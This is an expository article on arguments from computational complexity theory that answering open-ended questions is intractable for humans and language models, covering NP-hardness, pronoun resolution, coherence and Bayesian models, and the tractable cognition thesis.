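# Arguments that answering open-ended questions is computationally intractable for people and for language models

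## What it means to say that answering questions is NP-hard

Some cognitive scientists and computer scientists argue that answering open-ended questions is computationally intractable. They argue that the work grows so fast with the size of the question, and of the knowledge needed to answer it, that no brain or machine could do it in general. Others accept that a machine might do it, but argue that nobody could produce such a machine by training it on examples. Both groups draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem (time, memory, random choices) grow with its size. Arguments that answering is hard go back to the late 1980s. The best-known argument that learning to answer is hard is the "Ingenia Theorem", which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024).

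To show that no machine can answer questions like a human, one has to show that it would need too much time, too much memory or too long a program. Aaronson (2011) explains why in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose that no conversation is longer than 10^20 bits, which is a generous limit. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, along with the reply a particular person would give next. A computer that looked up its replies in this table would answer just as that person does. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but because it is finite, no theorem about what is computable in principle rules out a machine that answers like a human.

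### Problems and running times

In complexity theory, a problem is a mapping from inputs to acceptable outputs. For example, multiplication is a problem, and 43 × 37 is one of its inputs, or instances. For question answering, the input is a question together with whatever the answerer knows, and the output is an acceptable answer. A question may have many acceptable answers, as "Name a river in France" does, or only one. Theorists mostly work with problems whose answer is yes or no, because these are easier to compare. An algorithm solves a problem only if it returns an acceptable output for every input, so a method that is nearly always right does not solve it.

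The size of an input, usually written n, is the length of its description. The running time of an algorithm is the number of simple operations it performs (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). Running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2^n. When n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 1.27 × 10^30. Aaronson's example is multiplication, which the school method does in about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. The fastest known method for the reverse task, finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, takes about 2^(∛n) steps, and most internet cryptography depends on factoring being so much slower than multiplication.

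Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and they call a problem intractable if it has no such algorithm. Aaronson points out that an algorithm that took 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be much faster than one that took n^10000, even though only the second counts as efficient. He still defends the convention, because the line between polynomial and exponential falls in the same place for almost any design of computer, and because polynomial-time algorithms have tended to be usable while exponential-time ones have not.

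### Sixty guests and two rooms

A host must divide sixty guests between two dining rooms while meeting a list of conditions. Suppose first that every condition names two people who must not share a room. The host can quickly find an arrangement or show that none exists. She puts Ann in the garden room, which forces everyone who cannot share a room with Ann into the hall, everyone who cannot share a room with one of those people into the garden room, and so on. If this would put somebody in both rooms, no arrangement exists. Otherwise, she repeats the process with a guest she has not yet placed, until everyone has a room. She never has to guess, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of guests and conditions.

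Now suppose each condition names three people who must not all be in the same room. Putting Ann in the garden room no longer determines where the other two go, because either can join her as long as the other doesn't. The host has to guess, work out the consequences, and go back if the guess fails. With sixty guests and two rooms, there are 2^60 possible arrangements, about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. For a hundred guests, it would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

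Yet if a friend hands the host a finished seating plan, she can check it in minutes by reading down the list, however hard the plan was to find. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a solution that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, such as seating with two-person conditions. Everything in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether everything in NP is also in P, though nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

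The hard problems are linked by reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that let a method for the second also solve the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Seating with three-person conditions (a form of what computer scientists call "set splitting") is NP-complete, and so are the travelling salesperson problem and Sudoku on boards of any size. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield polynomial-time methods for all of them, and P would equal NP.

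To prove that question answering is NP-hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into questions; translating in the other direction would not prove it. Any case of the dinner party problem becomes a question if one writes out the guests and the conditions and adds "Can this be done?" A system that correctly answered every possible question in polynomial time would answer all of these too, so answering every possible question is NP-hard.

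That result is easy to prove, and it depends heavily on how the problem is defined. If "I can't tell" counts as an acceptable answer, the translation does not prove that the problem is hard, because a system could give that reply every time and never be wrong. If the problem includes only questions that people actually ask one another, it may contain almost no puzzles with hundreds of guests. A serious argument that question answering is NP-hard therefore has to defend its choice of inputs and acceptable outputs, which is often harder than the proof itself.

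### Coin tosses and promises

Algorithms may also make random choices. The class BPP, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time, contains the yes/no problems that a coin-tossing algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on each input. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired, so the exact figure of one in three is not important. BPP matters here because learning programs work from random samples. A proof that learning is NP-hard therefore has to rule out coin-tossing algorithms as well, which requires assuming that some problems in NP lie outside BPP. This assumption implies P ≠ NP and is likewise unproven, though widely believed. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists both assumptions among those behind the claims that human-level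 language is too hard to compute or to learn.

In a promise problem, the input is guaranteed to be one of two kinds, and the algorithm only has to tell which. It may return anything on other inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues start their proof from a promise problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the algorithm can draw examples from a source of data. The promise is that either some short, efficient program predicts the data perfectly, or no short program predicts them more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are far apart and a promise never makes a problem harder.

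### What follows from NP-hardness

An NP-hard problem can still have methods that are faster than brute force. For example, a host who doesn't want three colleagues sitting together can abandon a half-finished seating plan as soon as it puts them together. Suppose her method is good enough that each extra guest adds a third to the work instead of doubling it. At a billion steps a second, sixty guests would take about three hundredths of a second and a hundred guests would take less than an hour, but three hundred guests would still take about 10^21 years. Better methods make larger inputs feasible, sometimes much larger, and that is enough for many practical purposes. But if P ≠ NP, no method can solve an NP-hard problem with an amount of work that stays polynomial on all inputs.

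NP-hardness also describes a problem over all its inputs, not a single question. For any one guest list, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so a one-line program that prints the right word answers that question. A problem can be hard only when one program must handle infinitely many inputs, and some subsets of those inputs may be easy. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but the instances in which each condition has only two parts are tractable, for much the same reason that the host's problem is easy when each condition involves only two people.

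However, if P ≠ NP, every fast method for solving an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, show this with an observation by the computer scientist Uwe Schöning. If a fast method failed on only finitely many inputs, one could store those inputs in a table with their correct answers and check the table before running the method. The combination would be fast and right on every input, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem if P ≠ NP. The argument doesn't establish how large the hard inputs are, or whether anyone would ever encounter one.

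Finally, NP-hardness is a property of a problem, so a proof of it covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, whether the algorithm runs on silicon or on neurons. If a standard computer could simulate a brain without an exponential loss of speed, then a bound on answering questions applies to people and machines alike. Aaronson insists that it applies to both, because all experience suggests that the problems theorists call intractable are at least as hard for humans as for computers. If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, he argues, they ought to be able to factor enormous numbers in their heads. He allows that people might be better at special cases, where they notice a larger pattern in a search problem that current programs miss. But he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that no efficient program could ever detect such patterns.

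NP-hardness alone does not imply that people answer questions and machines never will. If a formal version of question answering is NP-hard, and brains are ordinary computers, people do not solve that version in full either.

### Three different claims

Discussions of whether question answering is intractable often run together three claims that have little to do with one another.

One meaning is that *computing the answer* is hard, so that no efficient program for the task exists. Cognitive scientists have found this to be true of many formal models of mental abilities. In their paper on heuristics, van Rooij and colleagues cite examples from vision, reasoning, planning, analogy, decision-making and language. In 2000, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument from the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. Guerzhoy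 classes this as an argument that human-level language *may* be intractable, since Fodor did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly.

Another meaning is that *learning* a program that answers questions is hard, even if the program itself runs quickly. For example, a coded message can be decoded quickly with the key, but recovering the decoding program from samples of plain and coded text can take impractically long. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem applies this claim to human behaviour in general. They explicitly allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so their result would hold even if all human thinking were computationally easy. Aaronson had already noted in a footnote, crediting the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program that could pass for human in conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

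The remaining claim, made by theorists who study the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is that such a *language model does too little computation per answer*. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, and a question may need more steps than that, even when it is easy by the standards of complexity theory. For example, a laptop can work through any realistic list of two-person conditions, but a device that must reply after a hundred steps, each dealing with one condition, cannot follow a chain of a thousand. The nearest category in Guerzhoy's taxonomy is insufficient "representation capacity", under which he compares language models with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones and so cannot add two integers of arbitrary length.

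The same evidence can count against one of these claims without affecting the others. Letting a language model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation, which bears on the claim about computation per answer. But it would not make an NP-hard problem tractable, because the number of steps needed grows faster than any polynomial. An efficient program that answered every question acceptably would refute the claim that computing the answer is hard, even if its author had found it by luck. It would not refute the claim about learning, which concerns whether a general method can find such programs from examples.

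## The case that computing an answer is hard in itself

### Puzzles written as questions

The quickest way to prove that answering is hard is to write a puzzle out as a question, as with the dinner party problem. Satisfiability, where the puzzle is a list of logical conditions, works just as well. For example, the conditions might be "A or B or C", "not A or not B or C", and "not A or B or not C", where A, B and C can each be true or false. If A means "Ann comes to the party", B means "Bill comes" and C means "Cleo comes", the conditions become: "Ann, Bill or Cleo comes. Ann stays away, or Bill stays away, or Cleo comes. Ann stays away, or Bill comes, or Cleo stays away." Adding "Can all of this be true?" turns the puzzle into an English question. Each condition rules out a different one of the eight possible guest lists, so five remain and the answer is "yes".

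A program can quickly translate any list of conditions in this way, inventing new names when it runs out of familiar ones, so answering every English question correctly is NP-hard.

Other problems are worse than NP-hard because no program can solve them. Suppose a program could correctly answer every question of the form "Does this program ever stop?" when given the text of a program and its input. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the first program to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if the answer is "no". When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the first program answers. That answer is wrong, so a program that answers every such question correctly can't exist. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work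 of 1936, and it applies to more than today's computers. According to the survey chapter *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, every attempt so far to define a mechanical procedure precisely has led to the same class of solvable problems.

Both proofs are valid, though the second needs questions of unlimited length, since a lookup table could answer all questions up to any fixed length. But the hardness comes from the puzzles in the questions, not from the English they are written in. The first proof would also show that following instructions is NP-hard, because one can instruct somebody to solve a puzzle. A person who hears three hundred conditions and replies "I see what you're asking, but I can't work it out" has understood the question. Some everyday questions contain such puzzles, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes, but the people who ask them usually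 settle for a timetable with few clashes. A hardness argument about ordinary questions has to concern something people do whenever they understand a sentence or look for an explanation.

### Who "he" is

The computer scientist Eric Ristad studied how hard it is to work out what pronouns refer to. Given the sentence "Jocasta loved her son", a person or a system must work out whom "her" refers to in order to say whose son Jocasta loved. In *Human Language Comprehension is NP-Complete*, Ristad (1991) proved that two formal models of this task are NP-hard. He claimed that the results rest on facts about language that any English speaker can check, whatever theory of grammar they prefer.

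One of the models in Ristad's *Complexity of Human Language Comprehension* (1988) concerns agreement. Two pronouns can refer to the same person only if their features, such as gender and number, do not clash. Ristad used this rule to translate graph colouring into a problem about pronouns. Graph colouring is the problem of deciding whether every point in a network can be given one of k colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and it is NP-complete for three or more colours. In the translation, each point becomes a pronoun and each colour becomes a person named in the text. Ristad also gives each point its own feature. If point 1 is linked to points 2 and 5, pronoun 1 has the value 0 for the first feature, pronouns 2 and 5 have the value 1, and the other pronouns have no value for it. Linked points thus become pronouns that clash, and finding a person for each pronoun amounts to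 finding a colour for each point.

This uses a new feature for every point, but no language has an unlimited supply of features. In a review of Ristad's book *The Language Complexity Game*, the linguist Manaster Ramer (1995) objects that the argument fails if the set of features is finite. Pronouns with identical features never clash with one another, and they clash with the same other pronouns, so as far as agreement goes they can all be treated as referring to one person. A language with eight kinds of pronoun would give a network of at most eight points, however long the text. Ristad's dissertation had defended unlimited features as an idealisation, citing the *Guinness Book of World Records* on Tabassaran, a North Caucasian language with a large but finite number of grammatical cases.

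By the time the book came out in 1993, Ristad had dropped the argument himself, because he had come to think that agreement requires more than the absence of a clash. You can ask about a single doctor, "Do they seem competent?" But in "Do they seem competent when he examines you?", "they" and "he" cannot refer to the same doctor. If pronouns for one person must match as closely as this suggests, the agreement problem is solvable in polynomial time. Manaster Ramer doubts that the stricter rule holds in every language and gives an apparent counterexample from Spanish, but he still rejects the original proof because of the unlimited features.

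Ristad's other model needs only "he" and "him", without any features. "He introduced him to him" has to be about three different people. The 1988 memo gives a longer example, "John thought Peter said he introduced him to him". The three pronouns must refer to three different men, but the sentence names only two, so at least one pronoun must refer to somebody else. If the three pronouns stand for the three parts of a condition such as "A or B or C", and reference to someone outside the sentence stands for "true", then grammar forces at least one part to be true, as the condition requires.

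The book's version translates satisfiability along these lines, with the "true" pronouns referring to a man called True. It also relies on sentences that leave out a verb phrase. Ristad held that in "Sue wanted Bill to kiss Mary and he did too", "he" cannot be Bill, because the listener fills in "wanted him to kiss Mary", and "he" and "him" there must be different people. Manaster Ramer reports that several linguists who are native speakers of English flatly reject this judgement. He adds that Ristad seems to allow the forbidden reading when the speaker stresses the right word, and that the book contains no complete example of what the translation produces. The part for the simplest possible condition begins "True met him, who he expected him to want him framed" and becomes harder to follow after that.

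Ristad (1996), in *Letters to the Editor*, replied that no sentences are missing, because the inputs to his problems are mental representations, not sentences. Manaster Ramer answered in the same exchange that the book does not fully specify the representations either. Manaster Ramer's argument is stronger, because a reduction has to define what it translates into, and no theorem can settle whether English imposes the constraints that this reduction needs.

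Ristad also argued that resolving pronouns is no harder than NP, but missing verb phrases again made this difficult to show. "The men ate their dinner but the women didn't" can mean that the women didn't eat the men's dinner or that they didn't eat their own. If listeners understand such sentences by copying the missing phrase and then finding new referents for the pronouns in the copy, phrases nested inside one another may force them to repeat the work exponentially many times. On that assumption, the 1988 memo proves that the task is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes all of NP and probably much more. In *Computational Structure of Human Language*, Ristad (1990) proposed a different analysis of the missing phrases, which he thought was better on linguistic grounds. Under this analysis,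 the task is back in NP. Manaster Ramer notes that one convincing set of examples could establish that resolving pronouns is NP-hard, but no set of examples could establish that every construction in every language stays within NP.

Even if the second model is right about English, the hardness depends on letting the number of pronouns grow without limit and using only grammar to work out what they refer to. A sentence with six pronouns and three possible referents has at most 3^6 = 729 readings, and a listener usually knows enough about the people involved to dismiss most of them. NP-hardness also doesn't explain the confusing sentence that the linguist Robert Berwick gave in a foreword to the book, which describes three friends-to-be with the words "he wanted him to introduce him to him". Ristad's own text says that constructions of this kind produce only networks that are easy to colour.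 Ristad also asked how people could understand pronouns at all if the problem was so hard. Anyone who accepts the tractable cognition thesis, which says that human abilities must be computable with realistic resources, would take the proof as evidence against the model.

### The explanation that fits best

Answering "Who ate the cake?" means finding the explanation that best fits everything one knows. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt described this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998), and intended the same description to cover analogies, the understanding of discourse, and people's impressions of one another.

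In their model, a thinker has a set of propositions and must accept or reject each one. A positive constraint links two propositions that fit together, such as a hypothesis and a fact it would explain, and it holds if she accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint links two propositions that conflict, and it holds if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of her choice is the total weight of the constraints that hold. Her task is to find the most coherent choice.

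Suppose that the cake has gone, that there are crumbs in the dog's basket, and that Tom says the kitchen door was shut all afternoon. The thinker accepts these three facts from the start. She still has to decide whether the dog ate the cake, whether Tom did, and whether the door really was shut. The constraints are:

- The dog's guilt would explain the missing cake (positive, weight 2) and the crumbs (positive, weight 3).
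- Tom's guilt would explain the missing cake (positive, weight 3).
- A shut door would explain Tom's remark (positive, weight 1).
- The dog and Tom are rival suspects (negative, weight 4).
- A shut door would have kept the dog out (negative, weight 2).

The weights add up to 15, and there are eight ways to decide:

| The dog ate it | Tom ate it | The door was shut | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 9 |
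| accept | accept | reject | 10 |
| accept | reject | accept | 10 |
| accept | reject | reject | 11 |
| reject | accept | accept | 10 |
| reject | accept | reject | 7 |
| reject | reject | accept | 3 |
| reject | reject | reject | 0 |

The best choice is to blame the dog, clear Tom and disbelieve him about the door. But suppose a thinker starts out believing that Tom did it, that the dog didn't and that the door was shut. Her coherence is 10. Changing her mind about any one proposition lowers it to 9, 7 or 3, and changing her mind about any two brings it to 10 at most, so she can improve only by reversing all three beliefs at once. In a larger network she may have to reverse dozens together, and sixty open propositions have as many combinations as there were seating plans for sixty guests.

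Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent choice is NP-hard, even though every constraint links only two propositions. The host with two dining rooms also had conditions about two people at a time, but her problem was easy because she had to meet every condition and could give up as soon as two of them conflicted. If she knew she couldn't meet them all and wanted to meet as many as possible, she would face an NP-hard problem that computer scientists call max-cut. Finding the most coherent choice is the same problem as max-cut when a coherence network contains only negative constraints of equal weight.

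The model is therefore hard because it demands the *most* coherent choice. A thinker who tossed a coin for each open proposition would satisfy half the total weight on average (the eight scores in the table average 7.5), but coming arbitrarily close to the maximum is also NP-hard. Van Rooij and Wright's *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* treats the model as a description of the human capacity to reach reasonable explanations. On that reading, the hardness is a problem for the theory as well as for programmers.

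The problem is still hard if probability replaces coherence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from causes to effects and a table that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing the probability of an event in such a network is NP-hard. The party puzzle illustrates one way to prove this. Separate fair coin tosses decide whether Ann, Bill and Cleo come. The network also has an event for each condition, which happens exactly when that condition holds, and a last event that happens exactly when all the conditions hold. The last event is built up in stages so that no table grows large. Five of the eight possible guest lists meet all three conditions, so the last event has a probability of 5/8. For any list of conditions, this probability is above zero exactly when the conditions can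 all hold together, so a fast method for telling whether it is zero would also solve satisfiability quickly. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence, with a value for every event in the network, is also NP-hard.

The problem is hard here because the arrows can form any pattern. Ann's coin affects all three conditions, which in turn all affect the last event, so we cannot work out the conditions separately and multiply the results. Exact calculation is fast in networks where at most one path connects any two events.

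### Any belief may matter

These models all start from a list of the facts and constraints that bear on the question. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argues from the frame problem that drawing up this list is the hard part. The time of day usually settles whether the corner shop is open, but it may also matter that today is a public holiday, that the street has no electricity, or that the owner's daughter is getting married. A person who knows these things will normally take them into account. Nobody could list all the relevant beliefs in advance, because almost any belief could be relevant when combined with suitable others.

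Fodor added that the best answer depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as how simple it remains once one adds the answer. A computer, as he understood it, works only on local features of the symbols it processes. It would have to search the whole body of beliefs, which would take far too long, or search only the relevant ones. But choosing those requires a judgement of relevance, and a rule of thumb for choosing them would require another judgement about when to trust the rule. Fodor concluded that the computational theory of mind has no good account of how people answer such questions, not that people cannot answer them.

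Going through everything one knows is tractable, however. Looking once at each of a million beliefs takes a million steps, and checking every pair takes only about 5 × 10^11. The work becomes exponential if beliefs matter only in combination and nothing indicates which combinations to try, because a million beliefs have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations. The holiday is relevant only together with the belief that the shop closes on holidays, but that is a pair, and a memory that linked shops to opening hours and opening hours to holidays would find it quickly. Fodor's conclusion therefore assumes that relevance has no structure that a fast method could exploit. He gives reasons to take this assumption seriously, but he doesn't give a formal problem that could be proved hard. For a formal result, Guerzhoy cites a 1988 paper by Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith to support the claim that the frame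 problem is intractable in general.

### People against Watson

In 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two experienced players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *Question answering by humans and machines* (2019), Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann ask what difference between people and such machines would remain after compensating for Watson's speed and memory. The abstract describes a comparison of people and machines and mentions no proof of NP-hardness, though the title suggests a result about how hard answering is.

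van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2016), in *Question Answering and Cognitive Automata with Background Intelligence*, had already worked out a comparison of this kind. In their model, a question is a string of n symbols and an answer is whatever string the answerer produces. They explicitly do not check whether answers are correct. A machine that replied "no" to everything would count as an answerer, so the model contains no task that could be NP-hard.

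They model a machine like Watson as an ordinary computer with a stored text of background knowledge for each question length and a "learning space", which keeps information from one question to the next within a session. They model a person as a series of finite-state machines, one for each question length. A finite-state machine's only memory is its current state, one of a fixed number, which it keeps from one question to the next. To give the person some power of reasoning, they let the finite-state machine send yes/no queries to a background computer that replies in a single step.

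Their first theorem is that a machine with much more learning space can hold sessions that a machine with less cannot. In their proof, a questioner recites very long numbers in order, a piece at a time, and the machine must confirm that each number follows the last. A machine with too little memory will eventually have the same memory contents after two different numbers, so it will not detect when the questioner jumps from one to the other.

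The next two theorems show that each kind of answerer can reproduce every session of the other. For a machine to imitate a person, its stored knowledge needs to be only slightly larger than a description of the person. However, the background computer may run forever on some queries. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore store, for each question length, the query on which that computer runs longest before it stops. Any query that runs longer will never stop. No program can find this query for every length, but the machine can use it once someone has written it down. The stored knowledge thus gets round Turing's result one length at a time, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledge that this gives both models powers that no real computer has.

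In the other direction, a finite-state machine that imitates the computer needs a separate state for everything the computer might have in its learning space. Twenty bits of learning space require about a million states, and each further bit doubles the number. The two kinds of answerer match at polynomial size only if the learning space grows no faster than the logarithm of the question length, a result that generalises a theorem about circuits that Nicholas Pippenger proved in 1979. This exponential growth is in the size of the modelled brain, not in the time it takes to find a right answer. It arises because the model gives the person no memory except a fixed set of states, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest that networks able to change their own states and connections might be a better model.

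## How people could answer questions that look intractable

People answer most questions within seconds. If computing a model's answers is NP-hard, the model can't be a complete description of how people answer questions. Either people face only questions whose answers are easy to compute under the model, or their answers often differ from the model's. Some cognitive scientists revise such a model, while others keep it and add that people approximate its answers, reach them by rules of thumb, or behave as if they had computed them.

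### The tractable cognition thesis

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), van Rooij discusses the claim that computational tractability limits which cognitive abilities people can have. She had set out the argument in her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003). Its first premise is that explaining an ability requires specifying which function it computes, that is, which output it gives for each input. The vision scientist David Marr treated this as a separate level of explanation, above the algorithm that computes the function and the brain tissue that runs the algorithm. The second premise is that brains are physical systems with limited time and space. The third is the invariance thesis, which computer scientists widely accept without proof. According to this thesis, realistic kinds of computer, such as Turing machines and neural networks, differ at most polynomially in the time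 they need for a given problem.

A psychologist who accepts these premises doesn't need to know how brains work to rule out a function that takes exponential time. Extra speed would hardly help, because if a task takes 2^n steps for n items, a brain a hundred times faster could handle only six or seven more items in the same time.

The thesis helps narrow down which functions people compute, since many different functions fit any finite set of observations of behaviour. Some psychologists object that tractability can't be a limit on people, because people effortlessly do things that are intractable according to current models. Van Rooij replies that if a model implies that a task takes centuries and people do it in a second, then either the model misdescribes the task or the theorist has drawn the line between tractable and intractable in the wrong place. A critic who doesn't think that cognition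 is computation can reject this reply, and van Rooij adds that repeated failure to describe cognition tractably would be evidence for the critic.

A hardness proof therefore gives theorists a reason to revise a theory, but not necessarily to abandon the framework behind it. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that logic was a hopeless model of everyday reasoning, partly because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Van Rooij considers this conclusion too drastic, since a proof about one function can't refute a whole framework. She also points out that there are hardness results for the probabilistic framework Oaksford and Chater preferred.

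She recommends finding out what makes a problem hard, and a dispute about vision shows how this can work. John Tsotsos proved that a model of matching an image to a target is NP-complete, and claimed that the work grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied with a method whose running time grows with the largest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, that is about 2.6 × 10^10 steps instead of 2^10,000. The model was hard only because it allowed enormous brightness values that eyes never have to handle.

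### Ten guests too many

Van Rooij's preferred standard of tractability builds on this idea. Suppose a host has invited a hundred people and then learns that some pairs of them dislike each other. She wants to know whether she can separate every such pair by withdrawing at most ten invitations. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-complete. A hundred guests form 2^100 possible groups.

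The host can avoid considering them all by starting with any quarrelling pair. At least one of the two has to go, so she considers two cases, one without the first guest and one without the second. In each case she looks for a pair that is still quarrelling and splits the case again. Every split uses up one of her ten withdrawals, so she ends up with at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases. If each case takes a hundred steps, one per guest, the total is at most 102,400 steps.

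Van Rooij compares these running times on a machine that performs ten thousand steps a second. The machine would need about ten seconds for 102,400 steps and 4.0 × 10^18 years for 2^100 steps. It would still need less than two minutes for a thousand guests and ten withdrawals, but almost three hours for a hundred guests and twenty withdrawals, because the running time now grows exponentially with the number of withdrawals, not guests.

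A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some feature k of its input if an algorithm can solve it in f(k) × n^c steps, where c is a constant and f depends only on k but can grow arbitrarily fast. In the host's case, f(k) is 2^k and c is 1.

A small k does not always help. Suppose the host wants to tell k = 10 guests about a change of plan, and wants everyone else to know at least one of the ten. This is the dominating set problem. Trying every group of k guests takes on the order of n^k steps. For a hundred guests that is 10^20, or about 320 million years on the same machine. Complexity theorists have strong evidence that no algorithm for this problem can confine the exponential growth to k.

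In 2001, the philosopher Marcello Frixione defended an earlier version of the thesis, that people can compute only functions that take polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this is too strict, because it would rule out a theory involving vertex cover even if people only encountered cases with a small k. She proposes instead that cognitive functions must be fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice. Without the condition that these features are small in practice, the thesis would exclude far too little, because every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable if k is the size of the whole input.

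This also answers the objection that hardness proofs concern the worst case, while people mostly face typical cases. Van Rooij replies that if the hard inputs never occur, people are solving a restricted version of the problem, and theorists should specify which one. She accepts that a problem can be easy on average when easy inputs are much more common than hard ones, but notes that theorists often don't know how common each kind is.

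### What might be small in a conversation

In a conversation, k could be the number of conflicts between the things a listener is considering. Van Rooij proved that finding the most coherent set of beliefs, which is NP-hard in general, is fixed-parameter tractable when k is the number of negative constraints. Suppose a listener has sixty open propositions but only five pairs that conflict. Those pairs contain at most ten propositions, so there are at most 2^10 ways to accept or reject them. Once she has settled those ten, only positive constraints remain, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best choice for the other fifty. She has about a thousand cases to consider, instead of the more than 10^18 combinations of all sixty.

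Another candidate is the number of pronouns that the listener still has to interpret, which may stay small however long the conversation is.

For probabilistic models, k could be the tree-width of the network, which is roughly how many events one has to consider together at any point in the calculation. In a story where each event depends only on the one before, the tree-width is 1, however long the story is. Exact calculation is tractable if the tree-width and the number of values each variable can take are both bounded (Kwisthout, 2016, *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, look for similar restrictions in a model of how people draw analogies.

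A theorist could make almost any model look tractable by assuming that some troublesome feature is small, so the choice of k needs independent support. Van Rooij (2018) says in *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* that researchers should check whether k is small in real life, then test in the laboratory whether people's performance breaks down when k is large. For example, if k is the number of conflicts, people should do worse on a short story with many contradictions than on a long one with few.

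The evidence so far is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. It describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails but van Rooij's version holds. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks people found harder were not the ones that are harder according to complexity theory.

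These candidates also do not fully answer Fodor. If almost any belief can bear on almost any other, the network of everything a person knows may have a large tree-width. People might still answer quickly by using only a small part of that network, but how they find the right part would still need to be explained.

### Nearly the right answer

Many psychologists who use probabilistic models keep the NP-hard function and say that people only approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation can be just as hard. For example, finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum. Finding an explanation whose probability is at least q is also NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1, so the problem remains NP-hard even if a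 one per cent chance of being right is enough.

An approximation can also score close to the best answer without resembling it. In the example of the missing cake, the thinker who blamed Tom had a coherence of 10, close to the maximum of 11, but her beliefs differed from the best choice on all three open propositions. Her answer is therefore not good enough for someone who wants to know who ate the cake.

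A third possibility is that people usually get the exact answer but sometimes make random mistakes. This doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable either, if people must usually be right on every input. A yes/no problem that a fast method could solve with at most a one-in-three chance of error on each input would be in the class BPP, and theorists assume that BPP contains no NP-hard problems.

Programmers nevertheless find that their approximate methods run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs work well on only some of the inputs that the model covers. Those may well be the inputs that people meet, but then the methods succeed because the inputs are restricted, and the theory should state that restriction. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, accept that some intractable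 functions have tractable approximations, but they regard these as exceptions and say that anyone who relies on such an approximation has to prove that it exists.

The restrictions that make approximation easy might be different from those that make exact calculation easy. Kwisthout (2015) said this was unclear for a problem closely related to finding the most probable explanation, and in 2016 he looked for such restrictions in the calculation of probabilities. If some are weaker than the restrictions exact calculation needs, approximation could explain how people cope with inputs on which exact calculation would be too slow.

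### Rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people answer many questions with fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that use little of the available information. Someone deciding what to do this afternoon might ask whether it is sunny, then whether she has read a book lately, then whether her favourite book is on the shelf. She acts as soon as the answers suggest something to do, without comparing all her options.

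In a passage that van Rooij quotes in her 2018 talk, Gigerenzer and his colleagues say that a model's computations must be tractable "in the real world in which people live", and they reject NP-hard models for this reason. They therefore agree with van Rooij about what a hardness proof implies, and Gigerenzer doesn't offer heuristics as a way to compute NP-hard functions.

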